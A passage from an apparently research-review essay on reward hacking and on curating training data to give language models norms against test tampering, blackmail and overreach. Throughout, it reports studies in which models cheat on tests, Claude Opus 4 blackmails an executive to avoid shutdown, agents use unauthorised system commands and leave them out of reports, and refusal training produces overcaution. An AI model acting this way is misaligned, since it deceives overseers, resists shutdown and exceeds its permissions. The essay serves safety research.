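The result may also depend on where the developer applies the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) applies it only to the prompt and leaves the response free to change. A language model predicts each word of the prompt as it processes the text, so training can keep these predictions close to the reference's. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was equal or better. A penalty on unlikely actions can't explain this, because the method doesn't penalize unlikely responses.

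The researchers argue that a model learns to cheat partly by changing how it represents the task internally. As evidence, they found that copying the internal activity produced by a prompt from one model to another could transfer cheating or reduce it. If they are right, a reference policy's internal representation of the task might be useful even when the policy cheats too often for an ordinary KL penalty to help.

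### Why some models stayed honest

A model might finish reinforcement learning without cheating because it has a norm against cheating, because it never finds the loophole, or because its honest work succeeds often enough. Two changes to the training would help distinguish these explanations.

| Reason for staying honest | If the prompt reveals the loophole | If the task has no honest solution |
|---|---|---|
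| A norm | Stays honest | Stays honest |
| Never finds the loophole | Starts to cheat | Stays honest |
| Honest work succeeds | Mostly stays honest | Starts to cheat |

The UK AI Security Institute's researchers made the first change, partly by accident. In one set of runs, their prompts didn't mention the loopholes. Instead, before reinforcement learning, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, then on ordinary instructions. With β = 0, both Olmo models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and neither GPT-OSS model did. On its own, this result might suggest that OpenAI's post-training had given GPT-OSS a norm against cheating.

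Then a configuration error combined the documents with the earlier prompt, which described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. This time, both GPT-OSS models learned to cheat. The document-trained models already knew about the loopholes, since they mentioned specific ones in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking. Their earlier honesty therefore seems to have depended on not recalling the loopholes while working on a programming problem.

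The difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS in the first set of runs may reflect the order of training rather than the models' characters. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before any post-training, while the GPT-OSS models were trained on them after OpenAI's post-training. The document-trained models learned to cheat only after the researchers encouraged exploration by allowing more attempts per problem and loosening the limit on how fast unlikely words could become more probable.

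Other experiments also suggest that resistance depends heavily on the loophole. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models fine-tuned on some exploits became noticeably better at others only when the prompt asked them to cheat, while GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily. The document-trained runs might lead one to expect the opposite order. EleutherAI's problems required many different exploits, whereas Qwen3-4B could use a single trick on every problem and was given a prompt that mentioned the function to replace.

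There is also good evidence that honest success helps prevent cheating. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three problem sets of different difficulty. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, all ten runs learned to cheat. On the easiest, where it initially solved 49%, six of ten did, and cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating. Part of the gap may come from how cheating was defined, since a run counted only if cheats outnumbered correct answers, and that threshold is harder to meet when correct answers are common.

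Much of this happens because training scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If eight of sixteen attempts solve a problem honestly and one passes by cheating, the cheat scores only 0.9 standard deviations above the group average, compared with 3.9 if it were the only success. Each honest solution gets the same score as the cheat, so training reinforces honest solutions eight times as often.

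The results in *Countdown-Code* suggest that honest success protects a model mainly while cheating is still rare. In the two models that learned to cheat without demonstrations, cheating rose sharply as their progress on the puzzle levelled off, which fits the explanation well. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B became less able to solve the puzzle as they cheated more, so they abandoned a method that had been working.

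Of these models, Llama 3.1 8B is the most likely to have a norm against cheating. It hardly ever cheated, despite having seen the same cheating demonstrations as the models whose cheating rates passed 96%. But it may have learned little from those few examples, or solved enough puzzles honestly that it didn't need to cheat. A norm shared by all Llama models is unlikely, because Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of 80% when the demonstrations were more concentrated. The fixed-size experiment did not include the 8B model.

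A stronger test would give Llama 3.1 8B puzzles with no solution, mention that it can change the test file without suggesting that it should, and count attempts to cheat before and during reinforcement learning. The main experiment by Golechha and colleagues came close to these conditions for other models, using problems that were almost impossible to solve honestly and a prompt that revealed the loopholes. All four models learned to cheat in most settings, so any norm against cheating they started with was too weak to prevent it there.

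## Can curated data put the missing norms into a reference policy?

Curated data can teach a model restraint, and it has worked best when it explains why restraint is right. But the strongest results are for blackmail and sabotage, and no published experiment has shown that such data makes test tampering or unrequested changes rare enough for a KL penalty to contain them. Deleting bad steps from agent runs has helped much less, because some traits of the model that wrote the runs seem to remain in the data.

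### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers

In the best-known test that Kutasov and colleagues set out to explain, an AI agent reads in company emails that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such behaviour: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left gaps that the pretraining prior filled. They mainly blamed the gaps because the safety data contained almost no tool use.

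Part of the evidence came from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that under another name it departs further from the character that safety training had shaped. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the problem. Developers who give the agent a new name might weaken its norms in the same way.

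They also ran a shortened version of the safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. It should have risen if the safety rewards had been accidentally encouraging it, so this is good evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against bad generalisation from other training, because these runs concentrated on safety data and left out most of the training for other skills. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, as the gap explanation predicts, but it could have done so even if the gap wasn't the original cause.

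### Examples of restraint, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios similar to their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that did not use those means. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

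They then sampled new responses with added instructions in the prompt, and removed those instructions before training. The best version of the instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to follow established rules, and to argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The model resisted the temptation in both sets of responses, but explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set.

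| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Declining the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Declining, with reasons (larger set) | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, since the results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts. The "reasons" were explanations written for the user, because the model's private reasoning was switched off.

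The advice data in the last row looks quite unlike the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only advises. In one example, the security architect of a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

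The quality of the advice mattered far more than its subject. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra data.

The advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A developer who trained an agent to leave one kind of test file alone could get a similarly misleading result.

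*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar weakness in training on examples alone. The researchers first trained on harmful requests that a model had blocked, contrasted with requests that had got through. This generalised poorly to new attacks, so they adapted Kutasov and colleagues' method for producing data.

The power-grid conversation is the closest in these datasets to ordinary overreach, because it is about who may authorise an action. In a version for `split_bill`, a developer might ask whether to borrow the administrator's password to get the tests running, and the answer would explain why the password's owner should decide. Whether such conversations would change what an agent does with a password is untested.

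### Documents about how Claude should behave

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the pretraining prior directly. They used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) on articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They then ran ordinary SFT on chat transcripts. With the best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

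None of the stories targeted blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and the stories narrated a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the particular virtues in the stories mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

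Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, so a chat transcript containing unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Even so, the trained models didn't fully associate what they learned with the assistant. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

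This approach needs much more text. Training on one dataset of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew. The advice data was about a hundredth of that size, but the two experiments started from different models and measured different things, so they don't establish that advice is a hundred times more efficient.

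### What lasted through reinforcement learning

A norm in the reference policy is of little use if the model loses it during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three had SDF on the constitution, followed by generic SFT, SFT on avoiding harm, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The researchers report that the versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout.

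This reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the data also encouraged. The cheating tests described earlier instead rewarded a model for breaking the rules, and Kutasov and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in that situation.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a less favourable test. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' published documents about well-behaved AIs. A second copy was trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

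The copies still differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. On tests with agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. These tests included coding problems with no honest solution, so any pass required cheating. Such problems are much closer to a hopeless `split_bill` than blackmail is. On some tests, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

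Blackmail was an exception, since the copy trained on good examples did better there. So Kutasov and colleagues' main measure, blackmail, may respond unusually well to documents about AI, perhaps because the scenario reads like science fiction and a failing test suite doesn't. The two teams also used different documents. Anthropic's discuss principles at length, while OpenAI's mostly describe an AI's choice in a fictional scenario, so the effect of better documents might have lasted longer.

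Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* how far a model's stated beliefs can diverge from the effects of later training. Learning to cheat on coding problems can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent this spread, and they wanted to know whether training it on documents beforehand could also prevent the spread. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training software.

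The model seemed to approve of reward hacking, including its own cheats, and defended this view in debates. But after reinforcement learning on problems with faulty tests, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. It also learned to cheat sooner, which is unsurprising because the documents described and excused the cheats.

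These documents argued for the opposite of a norm, so the experiment doesn't show that documents against cheating would fail. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can create a new association but struggles to override an existing one. In a second experiment, they used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat did adopt those opinions. If Jose and Stastny are right, a rule such as "ask before using a password you find" may be easier to teach than the message of the first documents, since it conflicts with few of the model's existing associations.

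Researchers also disagree about models trained to comply with every request. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* (2026) reports that SDF, combined with questions about the model's character during SFT and reinforcement learning, can reduce several of these models' faults. Jose and Stastny read the same research as showing that the documents themselves did not improve alignment. Both claims can be true if the questions, rather than the documents, reduced the faults.

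### Why deleting bad steps may not be enough

The methods above add to the training data, but developers of agents more often filter it, as Tao and colleagues did when they removed runs that had modified tests. May Dixit's *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, the experiment on leaks described earlier, shows a limit of filtering that Dixit calls *phantom transfer*.

Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the adversarial runs. Each task was innocent, but the prompt required the agent to discover an obstacle and remove it with a system command. Dixit also instructed the model to present such commands as routine administration and to leave them out of the final report to the user. In one run, an agent analysing students' coursework finds that a monitor for the campus printers is using the processor, and lowers the monitor's priority. This counts as overreach here because the agent uses an unauthorised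 method for a legitimate task.

For the filtered version, Gemini removed the harmful steps and any mention of their results. The table adds leak rates for two more training sets to those given earlier.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
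| Adversarial runs with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Adversarial runs | 24.9% |

About half of the increase from 4.6% to 24.9% also appeared after fine-tuning on Gemini's harmless runs, so some of it comes simply from fine-tuning on this kind of data. The other half appeared only when the prompt had called for adversarial behaviour, and filtering removed almost none of it. The change was also narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3% for every model and no model schemed in a separate set of tests.

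Dixit proposes that the adversarial intention affected the whole run, including its choice of tools and the order of its steps. Such small clues could add up. Suppose a thousand runs each keep five steps, and each step is 1% more probable from a model that pushes obstacles aside than from a careful one. Together, the 5,000 steps are 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, times more probable from the first model, although nobody reading a single run would notice anything. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to the whole set at once, even though it doesn't perform this calculation.

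The filter may also have done harm by removing checks on whether the agent had permission. Gemini's instructions were to delete these checks, and one sample step marked for removal was a call to the tool `verify_access_permissions`. The filtered runs would then show an agent that never checks what it is allowed to do. This can't easily explain the whole gap, since the prompt for the harmless runs didn't include a request for permission checks either. Dixit didn't test whether removing the checks did harm.

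Dang and colleagues had a second model examine all 1,200 plans from their deletion-prone teacher that had passed the keyword filter and reject any that even hinted at destruction. It rejected one plan. Students trained on the rest still chose a destructive action first 41.8% of the time, no less often than before. The remaining plans were, if anything, more cautious than those from a control teacher, so a student that copied only the visible actions should have become safer.

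In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to game the tests, and kept only the 146 solutions that didn't. Training the model on these honest solutions without the prompt made it game tests more often. The solutions included the model's reasoning, which mentioned a test in half of them and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. The training had therefore reinforced thinking about the tests as well as writing honest code.

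The effect varied with how often each model cheated before training. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often, cheat less. All three cheated more than versions trained on data that kept the original prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues used the same technique for the opposite purpose. They sampled responses under a prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, kept the ones with good outcomes and removed the prompt before training. In both cases the model learned some of the thinking the prompt had encouraged, as well as the final action. Azarbal and colleagues have since turned their finding into a remedy called *recontextualization*, which generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trains the model on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it.

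### Datasets about permission and scope

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests tool choice, which is closer to the routine decisions of a coding agent. Its 544 scenarios each give an agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have narrow permissions, and three have broader ones, such as administrator access. The narrow tools sometimes fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. The researchers count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

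Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the eleven models. Failures made the behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent whose third repair of `split_bill` has just failed is in a similar position.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. These results support the earlier distinction between obeying a harmful request and overreaching on a harmless one.

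Yang and colleagues therefore wrote demonstrations for this decision. In each, the agent compares what the tools are allowed to do, recognises that a failure is temporary, and tries another narrow tool. They used these runs for SFT, then applied reinforcement learning that penalised unnecessary escalation and gave some credit to runs that failed without escalating unnecessarily. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of tool use.

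This is the most relevant positive result for overreach, with two reservations. The agent was allowed to use every tool, so choosing a broad one was unwise rather than unauthorised. The 27.0% also reflects both stages of training, so we can't tell from it how the model would have behaved as a reference policy after SFT alone.

Datasets that include asking a person as an option tend to be used to train a separate reviewer instead of the agent. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) labels an agent's proposed steps as ones to execute, refer to a human or refuse. In one of its tasks, setting up a new colleague's account begins harmlessly but ends with granting administrator rights. Other tasks involve requests that rely on someone else's supposed approval. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) trains a similar reviewer to tell an agent to proceed, revise its plan or refuse. Such a reviewer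 can stop an agent from using a password, but the reference policy doesn't change unless the developer also trains it on the corrected runs.

Data curation now leaves slightly more room for honest reports of failure. *TrajLong* (2026), which draws on real software and office tasks, rejects unfinished runs but accepts completed attempts that ran into an explicit external constraint. It might therefore keep a run in which the agent tried to install a missing package, was denied permission and said so.

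### What each method changes and costs

| Method | Likely effect on the reference policy | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bad runs or steps | Fewer overreaching actions to imitate, though the generator's other habits can remain | Cheap, but can also remove permission checks and honest failures |
| Adding examples of restraint | Restraint becomes more probable in similar situations | Someone must create the situations, and the lesson may not carry over |
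| Giving reasons | The model weighs limits before acting, including in less familiar situations | A capable model must write or rewrite every response, and its judgement sets the standard |
| Changing the pretraining prior | The model expects better of AI characters where other training has gaps | Hundreds of millions of tokens, with effects that may fade |

Kutasov and colleagues combined these methods and found that the improvements added up. Removing bad runs is still worthwhile, because the direct examples in *Countdown-Code* did so much damage. Beyond that, Dixit's results suggest discarding every run from a badly prompted generator instead of editing the runs.

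Under a KL penalty, though, even large improvements may not be enough. Suppose reasons reduced test tampering as much as they reduced blackmail, by a factor of 22. On a task with no honest solution, a reference that tampered in 0.1% of runs would then tamper in about 0.0045%. At β = 0.1, the best policy's tampering rate would fall from 96% to 50%. On the task that the reference solves honestly 40% of the time, the same improvement would cut tampering from 0.25% to about 0.01%. Better data therefore reduces tampering by the largest factor on tasks where the penalty already kept it rare.

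### Too much caution

Examples of restraint can also teach a model to hold back when it shouldn't. Dang and colleagues' control student, whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions, avoided deletion in 82.7% of tasks where policy required deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Despite this caution, the student destroyed things more often than the original model did in ordinary episodes.

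Refusals spread in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that fine-tuning chat models to refuse harmful requests pushed their refusals of harmless but alarming-looking ones above 20%. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that even without training, placing 20 examples of refusal in an agent's prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ordinary tasks from 0% to 14.8%. The rate for one of the Qwen models in the same test rose only to 0.8%, so the effect isn't inevitable. A reward for being helpful can limit it. The search agent in *SafeSearch* (2025) refused more than twice as often when its developers left that reward out.

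Making the reference policy more cautious across the board doesn't help the KL penalty discourage tampering. Suppose curated data makes the reference stop and ask in half of its attempts at `split_bill`, whatever it was about to do. Honest success falls from 40% to 20% and tampering from 0.1% to 0.05%. Their ratio is unchanged, so the best policy still tampers in 0.25% of runs. It asks only about once in 8,800 runs, because a run that stops to ask earns no reward. To get a policy that asks instead of tampering, the data would have to replace tampering specifically with asking, and the reward would have to give some credit for asking.
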